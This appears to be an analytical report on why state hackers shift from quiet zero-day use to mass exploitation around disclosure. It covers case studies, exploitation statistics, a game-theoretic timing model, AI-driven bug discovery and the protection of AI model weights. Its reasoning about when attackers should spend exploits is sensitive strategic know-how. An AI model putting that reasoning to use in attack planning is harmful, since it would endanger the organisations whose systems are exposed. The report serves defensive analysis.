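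The length of the quiet phase did not predict what came next. The longest, at Barracuda, was followed by no known new victims, while the Ivanti group hacked more than 1,700 gateways after a quiet phase about a sixth as long. The quiet phases for SharePoint and Chrome may seem short only because investigators missed the earlier attacks.

In most of the episodes, the attackers could have learned of the trigger from public sources: an announcement, a patch, published exploit code or a change to Chromium. UNC4841 could watch the clean-up from inside the hacked appliances. Exchange is the only case where the timing seems to require a leak, and even there the attackers may have got the exploit from the leak without learning when the patch would come.

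The products also limited what the attackers could do. Mass break-ins or attempts followed where anyone on the internet could reach the product and its owners had to install the patch themselves, as with Exchange, NetScaler, Ivanti and SharePoint. Barracuda's gateways and Chrome each lacked at least one of these conditions, so the absence of mass hacking there is weak evidence that the attackers chose to hold back.

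Ivanti was also the only vendor to leave customers without any patch for weeks after disclosure. That gave UTA0178 an unusually good opportunity, but one case cannot show whether the group would have acted differently if a patch had been ready.

### How often does a quiet campaign end in a surge?

The table cannot show how often disclosure leads to a surge, because it includes only episodes in which someone reported one. Finding the true rate would require a list of state zero-day campaigns that also included those that stopped after disclosure.

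Such a list would be hard to compile because mass attacks are much easier to notice than quiet campaigns. Suppose, with invented figures, that states run 20 zero-day campaigns and five end in a surge. Investigators hear about all five, but discover only three of the 15 that end quietly. In the public record, surges then follow five of eight campaigns, or more than 60 per cent, although the true share is 25 per cent.

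Quiet campaigns can also last longer than the logs that would show how they began. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 122 days between break-in and discovery in the espionage cases the company investigated in 2025. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, the backdoor that the Ivanti attackers also installed at MITRE, lasted 393 days on average. Both figures exclude intrusions that nobody has found. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so an investigator may find the intruder but be unable to tell which flaw let them in. Counts of attacks on that flaw will then omit the break-in.

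Publicity can create the opposite error, because owners and security companies may blame a famous flaw for break-ins that happened in other ways.

### Campaigns that did not follow the pattern

The most useful counterexample is the Ivanti zero-day that became public in January 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute its exploitation to UNC5221, the group that had attacked Ivanti's gateways a year earlier. No known report connects the zero-day with another mass attack by that group, though a smaller surge could have gone unnoticed. If the attribution is right, the group's behaviour in 2024 was not a fixed routine.

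A state group may hurry to attack before its targets install a patch, yet still limit whom it attacks. APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, reportedly began using CVE-2026-21509, a flaw in Microsoft Office, within 48 hours of Microsoft's patch in early 2026. It used the flaw against chosen targets.

Criminals can also exploit a vulnerability quietly at first. Charrier and colleagues describe attacks on Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations. The attackers were exploiting it by 9 August 2025, and suspicious activity went back to 10 July. In late September, someone claiming to belong to the extortion group CL0P sent large numbers of emails to executives, saying they had stolen their companies' data. The campaign became obvious because the criminals had to contact their victims to demand money. Extortion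 rose, but the emails alone do not show whether the number of break-ins did too.

Attackers other than Chinese spies also share exploits or find the same flaw at about the same time. In mid-July 2025, Charrier and colleagues saw UNC2165, a criminal group with prominent members in Russia, exploiting CVE-2025-8088, a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR. Other attackers were using the flaw around then, including a cluster that may overlap with RomCom, a Russian group involved in both crime and espionage. The dates alone do not show whether the groups had a common supplier, copied each other or found the flaw separately.

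### Does PHP2Shell fit?

PHP2Shell is a pair of vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, that affect PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Unit 42 retracted its claim that attackers had used these flaws to enter a European government agency, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). The company had assumed the link because the agency ran a vulnerable PHP application, but it could not confirm how the intruders got in. Its original report, which said they had reached password hashes (scrambled passwords) and login secrets within two hours, had made PHP2Shell look like another case of state hackers exploiting a newly disclosed flaw.

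The Hacker News also describes a campaign found by CYFIRMA, a threat intelligence company. The attackers used 21 hacked machines to scan 216 selected hosts in government, finance, aviation and other sectors. CYFIRMA linked them with moderate confidence to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group, partly because it recognised two names the attackers used in a private chat channel. Names are easy to imitate, so this part of the evidence is weak.

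Even if CYFIRMA is right, PHP2Shell does not fit the pattern so far. CYFIRMA describes the targets as unpatched or only partly protected, and its findings do not show that the group knew of the flaws before disclosure. Although the flaws were already public, the attackers also behaved like a group that wants to avoid attention. They scanned slowly and stopped using a machine as soon as a target blocked it.

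### What Google's count of 90 zero-days includes

To measure state surges directly, researchers would need to know when attackers broke into each victim's systems, who the attackers were, and when they could first have expected exposure. No regular industry statistics include all three.

Google's annual review is the closest thing to a list of zero-day attacks. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 that attackers had exploited before a patch was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They combined Google's own findings with public reports that they considered reliable but could not always check. They expect the numbers to change as investigators discover older attacks.

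Google attributed fewer than half of the 90. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives the following breakdown of 42 zero-days by who exploited them first:

| First exploited by | Zero-days |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors | 15 |
| States | 12, of which 7 China |
| Financially motivated criminals | 9 |
| Probably China | 3 |
| A group possibly mixing crime and espionage | 1 |

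These categories add up to 40, and the article does not account for the other two. Charrier and colleagues put the total for Chinese groups at ten or more, presumably the seven firm cases plus the three probable ones. They had attributed 12 to Chinese groups in 2023 and five in 2024. The number for North Korea fell from five in 2024 to none in 2025. With numbers this small, a few new attributions could change the trend.

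The 12 state cases also understate how often governments use zero-days, because spyware vendors sell to governments. For the first time since it began tracking zero-days, Google attributed more of them to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

The review provides some evidence that the products in the first table are typical. Edge devices and security appliances were involved in just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups, and in four of the seven episodes. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of all zero-days, although Charrier and colleagues think better concealment by attackers may explain part of the recent fall.

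The count includes each vulnerability only once, so it cannot show surges. A flaw that a group used against one ministry counts as much as one it used against thousands of companies. The count also does not show whether attacks increased before the patch, after it, or not at all.

### What a negative time-to-exploit means

Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure is the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. A negative figure means that, on average, exploitation came before the patch. Help Net Security reported that the figure fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025.

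The mean could be minus seven days even if most attacks began after a patch. For example, this would be the mean if attackers first exploited one flaw 30 days before its patch, a second two days after its patch and a third seven days after. Kutscher takes the figure to mean that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released", but a mean alone cannot show how often that happens.

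In Mandiant's earlier data, 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 (70 per cent) were zero-days. Yet the average time to exploit that year was plus five days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. The change from a positive to a negative average therefore does not mean that zero-days went from a minority of cases to a majority.

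A surge would not normally affect the average, which depends on the date of the first attack. In the Ivanti case, that attack came on 3 December 2023, and the average would be the same whether the group then hacked 20 gateways or 1,700. A group that breaks into its first victim six months before the patch and never speeds up lowers the average much more than one that starts a mass attack the day before the patch.

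### How many flaws attackers exploit by publication day

VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, collects evidence of exploitation from many sources. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers all 884 flaws, including older ones, for which VulnCheck first saw such evidence in 2025. It uses the date each flaw's CVE record appeared to approximate when defenders learned about the flaw. Attackers had exploited 28.96 per cent of the flaws on or before that date.

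*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share later fell to 23.43 per cent in the first half of 2026, or about 116 of 495 flaws, from a slightly revised 28.93 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. These two changes are compatible, since attackers can start sooner on flaws that are already public while zero-days make up a smaller share of the total.

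An attack on or before the day a CVE record is published is not necessarily a zero-day attack. A vendor may release a patch before the record is published, as SonicWall did with its silent fix in 2024, so an attack between those dates would be an n-day attack. An attack on publication day might have started a few hours after the announcement.

State hacking also makes up an unknown and probably small part of the sample. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in early 2026, many of them in WordPress plugins. Such flaws are useful to ordinary criminals. VulnCheck (2026) reported that the number of new flaws it could link to named state groups fell by 13 per cent overall, although the number linked to China rose. Like Google's total, this count of flaws does not show how many victims each one had.

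Other data suggest that the attackers who join in after disclosure are doing so sooner. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) says that the time between disclosure and mass exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. In several incidents, attackers installed cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites. This resembles the change between the two NetScaler episodes, but it concerns latecomers exploiting flaws that were already public.

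Garrity found no matching growth in the number of flaws that attackers exploited early. About 200 flaws reached VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in his comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. Attackers may have become faster at mass attacks on popular products without exploiting more flaws early.

### Do scanning spikes predict disclosures?

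For *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* (2026), GreyNoise searched its sensor network's records of internet scanning and attacks for activity that rises before disclosure. The study covered 18 makers of network equipment between 14 December 2025 and 27 March 2026. GreyNoise found 104 periods of several days with above-average activity against a particular product. In 68 cases, the same vendor later published a vulnerability, with a median delay of 11 days.

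Andrew Morris, GreyNoise's founder, told CyberScoop that "virtually every time" the company sees a large spike of this kind, somebody knows about a vulnerability. If he is right, the spikes could include surges by groups that expected exposure. The study's numbers support this much less strongly than his remark suggests.

Large vendors disclose vulnerabilities so often that many spikes in attacker activity would shortly precede a disclosure by coincidence. About half of the spikes were followed by a disclosure within three weeks, 36 per cent more than chance would produce, according to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* (2026). GreyNoise's percentages imply about 53 such spikes. If the 36 per cent is a relative increase, chance would account for about 39 of them.

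The study also matched spikes and disclosures by vendor, so the attackers may have been interested in a different flaw or even a different product. The results for each kind of activity, which Cybersecurity Dive reported, add to this doubt:

| Activity | Spikes | Followed by a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 42 | 57% |
| Password guessing | 18 | 56% |
| Attempts to run code remotely | 12 | 42% |

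Password guessing does not require a vulnerability, yet disclosures followed it almost as often as they followed scanning. Attempts to run code are the closest of the three to using an exploit, and disclosures followed them least often. With only 12 such spikes, the difference could be due to chance, but the table gives little support to the idea that the attackers usually knew about the unpublished flaw.

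GreyNoise reported a stronger pattern in its earlier study, in which disclosures followed 80 per cent of 216 spikes within six weeks, compared with nearly two-thirds in the newer study. But the earlier result came from a subset of products from eight vendors in which GreyNoise had found the pattern, so it may not apply to other products. GreyNoise sells this kind of information and has an interest in showing that it is useful as a warning, though it cautioned readers to treat the newer findings as hypotheses to investigate.

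The most suggestive example is CVE-2026-20127, a critical flaw in Cisco's software for managing networks. GreyNoise saw eight spikes against Cisco products before the disclosure on 25 February 2026, the first 39 days earlier. Five came in the last 18 days, when the number of sessions rose while the number of internet addresses behind them fell by 81 to 95 per cent. GreyNoise thought this was consistent with a few determined attackers taking over from a broad search for targets.

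Cybersecurity Dive reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw itself, but in its summary GreyNoise said only that the activity targeted Cisco. The traffic could have come from a group rushing to use its exploit before disclosure, or from people attacking older Cisco flaws. To tell which, investigators would have to find the exploit for CVE-2026-20127 in the recorded requests, then establish who sent those requests and whether the senders hacked more organisations as disclosure approached.

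## Why a state would spend an exploit before it is fixed

A group that uses an exploit today may lose it because the attack could lead defenders to the flaw, but if the group waits, the vendor could fix the flaw first. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically. The paper does not discuss surges, but its model shows why a group that had been patient for months might suddenly attack almost anyone.

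### The rule for when to attack

The attacker in the model has one exploit and decides in each period, which the paper sets at a year, whether to use it. The attacker knows what it could gain by attacking now, but only how likely each possible gain is in later periods. The model uses these quantities:

- *s*, the stakes, is what the attacker would gain by using the exploit now.
- *S* is the probability that the exploit still works in the next period if the attacker uses it.
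- *P* is the probability that it still works in the next period if the attacker does not use it.
- *w*, the discount factor, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today.
- *V* is the exploit's value to its owner, including all future uses.

Axelrod and Iliev call *S* stealth and *P* persistence. Here, persistence is a property of an unused exploit, not an intruder's continued access to a hacked system.

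An attacker who uses the exploit gains *s* at once and has a probability *S* of still owning something worth *V* in the next period. The total is *s* + *wSV*. An attacker who waits gains nothing now and has *wPV*. Attacking is therefore at least as good as waiting when

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from attacking. *P* − *S* is how much an attack lowers the chance that the exploit will keep working, and *V* is what the attacker loses if the exploit stops working.

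The value *V* depends in turn on how choosy the attacker is. If *q* is the probability that the stakes are high enough to attack, and *G* is the average gain when they are, then

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

Solving this for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

### A worked example

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, and *w* is 0.95. No patch is expected soon, so *P* is 0.95, but each use is risky, so *S* is only 0.5. If the group attacks only when the stakes are 4 or more, *q* is 1/2 and *G* is 5. The formula gives *V* = 2.5 / 0.31125, or about 8.0. The cut-off is 0.95 × 0.45 × 8.0, or about 3.4, so the group is right to ignore stakes of 3 or less.

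Suppose the group learns a patch is coming. *P* falls to 0.1 and *S* to 0.05. The exploit is worth about 3.7, and the cut-off falls to about 0.2, so even the lowest stakes justify an attack.

In the paper, the stakes change over time, for example when a war breaks out. To apply the model to a surge, one can treat the stakes as the values of different targets. With a cut-off of 3.4, a foreign ministry might qualify as a target and a small business would not, but both qualify if the cut-off falls to 0.2.

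| Situation | *P* | *S* | *V* | Cut-off | Stakes worth an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch expected | 0.95 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 4 to 6 |
| Patch coming | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 0.2 | All |
| Flaw already public, no patch yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.7 | 0 | All |
| No patch expected, attacks hard to detect | 0.95 | 0.90 | 24.3 | 1.2 | 2 to 6 |

These results come mainly from the gap between *P* and *S*. When the patch is coming, the cut-off falls to about a twentieth of its earlier level. The gap shrinks to a ninth, while the exploit's value only halves. The exploit is three times as valuable in the last row as in the first, yet the group should use it more freely because using it adds little risk.

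The gap can close in two ways. A coming patch lowers *P*, so saving the exploit preserves little. Disclosure without a patch raises *S* relative to *P*, because an attack can no longer reveal a flaw that everybody knows about. The Ivanti attackers were close to the second situation on 11 January 2024. No patch was due for more than a week, so the exploit was still useful, but saving it would no longer keep the flaw secret.

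The result does not depend much on the exact figures. If a patch is only days away, the period must be days instead of a year and *w* is almost 1, but the cut-off is still about 0.2. An exploit that survived the patch might also regain its old value of 8.0, which would raise the cut-off to about 0.4, still below the lowest stakes.

Axelrod and Iliev add that waiting is more worthwhile when very large gains are possible but rare. If the six possible gains are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a group with no patch in sight should attack only for 16 or 32. If a patch is coming, the group should attack for any of them. The stakes vary little from month to month for criminals who sell stolen card numbers, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that these criminals should use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible.

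### How well the model fits

Axelrod and Iliev tried the model on four historical cases. One was Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They thought it probably had a short shelf life because it relied on four zero-days, so its makers had reason to use it early. Another was China's 2010 halt of rare-earth exports to Japan, an economic weapon that could have lasted for years if unused. Under the model, China should have waited, so Axelrod and Iliev concluded that it had probably acted too soon. That is a reasonable way to use a model meant to guide decisions, but it means the case could not count as evidence against the model. Axelrod and Iliev also estimated *P* and *S* after the events, when it was easy to choose values that fit.

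The surges since 2021 are a somewhat better test, because the dates of patches and disclosures show roughly when *P* or *S* must have changed. The Ivanti surge fits best. The Exchange surge would fit if the attackers knew that a fix was close, but nobody has established that they did.

The Chrome attackers only partly fit this explanation. If the developer built BlueMoon from the fix in Chromium's code, the kit was short-lived from the start, and its users had little reason to wait. Anyone who stole DEVCORE's Exchange exploit would also have had reason to attack widely from the first day, since they would probably have known that Microsoft already had the report. A surge can therefore come from new users who have little time before a patch, even if the original group does not change its behaviour.

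The model also predicts that attackers would have hurried to use the Ivanti exploit after the disclosure of January 2025, and beforehand if they saw it coming. As far as is known, the original group did not launch a mass attack after the disclosure. In September 2026, rumours of a NetScaler zero-day were on Reddit two days before the patch, but there is only weak evidence that the first attackers sped up. Either some surges went unnoticed or the model leaves out drawbacks that matter to real groups.

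### What the model leaves out

An attacker also risks blame, and hacking thousands of organisations can lead to indictments, sanctions or retaliation even if the exploit was about to expire anyway. Axelrod and Iliev say that an attacker should count any political damage from an attack in its gains and losses, but they do not estimate it. Suppose that blame reduces the group's gain from every attack by 2. With a patch coming, the group should then attack only for stakes of 3 or more, which makes it less choosy than before but still leaves some victims alone.

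A shortage of staff would also make attackers selective. The BlueMoon groups tailored their emails to particular people, so each new target took work, and they might have chosen few targets even if blame did not worry them. Exchange attackers could install web shells with a script, and many of the shells that Hudak examined had never been used. Those attackers were probably limited by the number of people available to read the stolen mail, but that did not stop them from collecting access to servers first.

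Access that outlasts the patch makes a surge more attractive than it is in the basic model. Suppose an organisation is worthless to a spy today but has a 5 per cent chance of being worth 6 next year. A lasting foothold there is worth 0.95 × 0.05 × 6, or about 0.29. That is far below the normal cut-off of 3.4 but above the cut-off of about 0.2 when a patch is coming. A group might therefore hack the organisation just in case, though the foothold is useful only if the owner does not find it before then.

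The model also does not cover how hard a group should work to keep the access it has, so it cannot explain the Barracuda surges, in which UNC4841 wrote new malware for gateways it had already hacked. The group was protecting its access, which follows from the same concern about the future but needs a different calculation.

Finally, the attacker has only one exploit and no rivals. Relaxing these two assumptions leads to some of the other explanations for surges.

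### Sharing makes patience less useful

In both the Exchange and Chrome cases, several groups used the same exploit before the patch reached users. Sharing could explain a rise in attacks even if no group was hurrying, because more groups would be using the exploit. Google believes that Chinese groups increasingly share exploits, which Computer Weekly also reports, so this explanation is plausible for later episodes too.

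But sharing also gives each group a reason to hurry, because the others may expose the flaw while it waits. Suppose, in the first row of the table, that four other groups get the exploit and that each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it in a given period. The chance that none of them does is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. *P* then falls from 0.95 to about 0.62 and *S* from 0.5 to about 0.33. The cut-off drops from 3.4 to about 1.5, so an attack becomes worthwhile at stakes of 2 and 3 even when no patch is expected. A common supplier could prevent this by telling its customers whom they may attack, but no evidence of such instructions has emerged.

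It is difficult to tell from dates alone whether a surge was caused by groups sharing an exploit or by an approaching patch, because a supplier may hand out an exploit just when it is about to expire. If sharing were the only cause, the surge should follow the day the groups received the exploit, whether or not a patch was near. Investigators would need to know that day, perhaps from messages between the supplier and its customers. Sharing does not explain the Barracuda case, where Mandiant saw one group with its own tools. In the Ivanti case, UTA0178 may have shared its exploit and web shell with another team, but the sudden change on the day after disclosure still needs an explanation.

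### Leaks and decoys

A leak can explain how attackers obtained an exploit or learned the date of a patch, as investigators suspected in the Exchange and SharePoint cases. The model explains how attackers with this knowledge decide whether to hack ten organisations or ten thousand. Most of the other surges can be explained without a leak.

Jacob Herbst of Dubex suggested that the Exchange attackers may also have wanted to hide their real targets among thousands of others. Mass exploitation gives spies some cover, because investigators have less time for each victim and find it harder to identify the group responsible when many groups are using the same exploit.

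A mass attack has the disadvantage of making every owner look for intruders. In the Ivanti case it also helped investigators directly, as Volexity recognised UTA0178's web shell on 1,700 gateways. A group that wanted to protect a few valuable break-ins might do better to stay quiet and leave the mass attack to criminals. In the Exchange case, a Shanghai security officer allegedly asked for a list of successful intrusions, which suggests that the officer wanted to use the access. The request is consistent with hiding some targets, but it does not show that anyone attacked the others as decoys. The BlueMoon groups chose their targets individually, so they did not create a mass of other victims among which to hide them.

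### If replacements are cheap

A state with another exploit ready loses little by burning the first. The model can include this if the attacker can always buy or build a replacement for a cost *c* that is lower than *V*. Losing the exploit then costs *c*, and the rule becomes

*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*c*

If no patch is expected and the replacement cost is 2, the cut-off in the example falls from 3.4 to about 0.9, so the group should attack everyone straight away.

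A steady supply of zero-days could make a state more willing to risk losing an exploit, but it doesn't explain why attacks surge at disclosure. Some groups seem to have such a supply. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists UNC5221 and UNC3886 among the Chinese groups that used the most zero-days in 2025, and UNC4841 had a new Barracuda zero-day about seven months after the company patched the first. But a group whose exploits were easy to replace would be careless throughout a campaign, whereas UTA0178 was careful for 39 days and then apparently attacked indiscriminately within a day of disclosure. UNC5221, despite its supply, is not known to have carried out a mass attack in early 2025.

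### How long does an unused exploit last?

The best-known estimates of *P* come from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) distinguishes between longevity, the time before a zero-day becomes public, and the collision rate, the share of vulnerabilities that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period. Federal Times reports that the study covered more than 200 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, of which 40 per cent were still unknown to the public.

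The zero-day flaws in Rand's study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Rand found no pattern that would let an owner predict which exploits would last. Severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones, nor did flaws in widely available programs disappear faster than those in rarer ones, according to The Intercept (2017).

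If the risk were the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years would give a *P* of about 0.87. RAND found that outsiders had discovered only about 5.7 per cent of a given stock after a year, a collision rate that would by itself give a higher *P* of about 0.94. Axelrod and Iliev had already cited a similar figure for web browsers, where researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of vulnerabilities within three years.

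Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, did not accept RAND's figures. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, he put the average shelf life of an exploit at "closer to 1 year", with a range of one month to three years. He thought security research had grown rapidly and vendors were patching more. Exodus sells replacements for expired exploits, so it has an interest in a short shelf life, but it also sees exploits that academic researchers do not.

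In the model, this difference greatly affects when a state should attack. Suppose using an exploit halves its chance of survival, as Axelrod and Iliev assume in one of their examples. With RAND's average life, the cut-off is about 2.7, so a state should ignore the two lowest stakes. With Brown's average life, *P* is about 0.37 and the cut-off is about 0.7, so a state should attack every available target even when it has no reason to expect a patch. The patience of the groups that quietly used Exchange, Barracuda and Ivanti flaws is easier to explain if they expected their exploits to last for years or thought careful attacks were unlikely to reveal them.

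RAND's sample was also small and possibly unusual, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on whether governments should report the flaws they hold. The RAND study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry most about rival spies who find the same flaw and keep it secret. The bug collision that DEVCORE inferred in the Exchange case may be an example. Such a collision leaves no public trace until somebody detects an attack.

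### What happens to stockpiles when AI finds bugs

The flaws RAND studied date from a time when people had to do most of the searching. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks.

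Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were high- or critical-severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as estimated. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14 per cent.

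In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had already responded to part of this criticism, saying that many reports were still within the usual 90 days for a fix, that it might have missed some patches, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Outsiders cannot check most of its figures, and Anthropic benefits if people think its model is powerful. But even a much smaller number of serious flaws would be a change from the situation RAND studied.

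A state with a secret exploit has to consider whether defenders will find the particular flaw it uses. A large number of discoveries doesn't make this certain, because a program may contain so many flaws that two searches rarely find the same one. Axelrod and Iliev cite a count of just over 400 serious problems found in Firefox between 2009 and 2012. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. The two counts may use different definitions of a vulnerability, so they can't be compared exactly, but a hidden Firefox flaw probably had a higher chance of being found in 2026 than in the earlier period.

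Robert Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, wrote in April that all code had become "a liability with a clock on it". *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (Joyce, 2026) directs this warning at organisations that rely on the code. Anyone who has an exploit for that code also has limited time to use it before the flaw is fixed.

### Does the model predict a rush?

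Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more bug-hunting would lower *P*, the chance that an unused exploit survives to the next period, and that owners would then use their exploits sooner and for lower stakes. They were thinking of the growing market for zero-days, but the argument also applies to bug-hunting by AI. If using an exploit halves its chance of survival, the minimum stakes that justify using it fall from about 3.5 when *P* is 0.95 to about 1.8 when *P* is 0.7.

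This would make attackers less choosy over months or years. It would not necessarily cause a surge, because the owner of an exploit does not know whether or when defenders will find the flaw. A surge is more likely when a vendor announces a large set of fixes. Anthropic noted that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. A group with an exploit for a product due for such an update might decide that waiting was too risky, even if it did not know whether its own flaw had been found.

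AI could also make attackers more patient. If defenders use it to recognise attacks sooner, *S* falls, and the wider gap between *P* and *S* raises the threshold. In an example from the paper with *P* fixed at 0.8, the best threshold rises from 1 to 3 as *S* falls from 0.8 to 0.1. AI's effect on attackers' patience therefore depends on whether it is better at finding unused flaws or at detecting attacks.

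Exploits could become easier to replace at first and harder later. For now, AI helps attackers as well as defenders find new flaws. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes a criminal group that used a language model to find a flaw in a popular administration tool and write an exploit for it. Google thought its discovery of the exploit might have prevented mass exploitation. If defenders eventually remove most of the flaws that such models can find, new exploits will become scarce, and states will have more reason to save the ones they have. This outcome depends on patches reaching users, and Anthropic has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

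### Has anyone seen a rush?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It covers flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. The average number of zero-days exploited each month rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in 2026, with 22 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). If the average of 11 includes August, the other seven months averaged nine or ten, and August accounts for more than half of the increase over 2025.

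The usual 90 days also ran out around August for flaws that the first Glasswing partners had found in the spring. States rushing to use old exploits before a wave of patches could have caused the jump, but so could better detection, criminals with AI tools, or chance, since monthly numbers this small vary a lot. The total counts flaws, not victims, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't explain the jump or break the total down by attacker.

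At least one state group used a zero-day quite selectively that month. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, relayed a Check Point report that the North Korean group Lazarus had used an unknown Windows flaw against defence organisations. The group approached its victims with fake job offers, as in earlier campaigns. That looks like ordinary espionage, although one case is little evidence of what other states were doing.

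Judging by Google's figures, AI seems so far to have sped up attacks on known flaws more than attacks on unknown ones. The number of exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, and zero-days account for less than half of that increase. Google suggested that attackers were using AI to study patches and published exploit code.

Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Hacktron, an AI agent used by defenders, found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more followed within seven days. They stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners, among other things. The report doesn't suggest that any of them had the exploit before disclosure, so the case resembles the exploitation of NetScaler by many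 attackers more than a state using a secret exploit before it is fixed.

In November, Google described a system that automated the whole process. It compared software before and after a patch, developed an exploit from the difference and carried out the attack, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. If such systems spread, a state that waits for a patch will have to share its remaining victims with other attackers almost immediately after the release, which gives the state another reason to act before then.

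Investigators could show that AI bug-finding had made states hurry only if they found exploits much older than the attacks that used them, aimed at targets the same groups would previously have ignored. BlueMoon, whose code also showed signs of AI assistance, partly meets the first condition because its Windows exploit dated from 2025. But its users still chose typical espionage targets, and their deadline was an ordinary Chrome update.

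## What the episodes imply for exploits aimed at AI laboratories

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, without its developer's restrictions, so states have a reason to steal them from the laboratories that build the most capable models. None of the seven episodes involved a known theft of weights. The episodes show how hackers behaved when an exploit was about to lose its value, and applying this to laboratories takes some guesswork.

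*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts, lists 38 methods of attack and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. It suggests measures for each level that build on those of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Deadline for critical updates to production systems | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
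| SL1 | Amateurs | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | 21 days | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 7 days | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their ordinary operations | 7 days | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 7 days | 8 |

The state groups in the episodes are probably the kind of attacker that RAND's security level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, theft from suppliers and physical break-ins as well as software exploits. A laboratory that defended perfectly against every exploit could therefore still have its weights stolen.

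### Where the flaw is

A laboratory's position depends on whose software contains the flaw.

| Location of the flaw | Who can set off a surge | Relevant cases |
|---|---|---|
| A product that thousands of organisations use | Any victim, the vendor, or a researcher who publishes exploit code | Exchange, Barracuda, NetScaler, Ivanti, SharePoint |
| Open-source software with a patch gap | The developers, when they publish the corrected code | Chrome |
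| The laboratory's own systems | The laboratory, when it finds the intruder | Barracuda, in part |

A laboratory can't control when a surge against a shared product begins. An unrelated company may detect an attack and so start a surge that reaches every customer. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows remote staff to reach sensitive systems through a VPN, so a hacked VPN gateway could give an intruder a path toward the model weights.

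Flaws in open-source code could affect both employees' browsers and the software that trains and runs models. RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other code.

A laboratory with good engineers can compile the corrected code itself instead of waiting for the official release. In the Chrome case, it would have had three weeks to do so before the first known attack. But it would have had to recognise the important fix among many others and run software that the developers had not finished testing.

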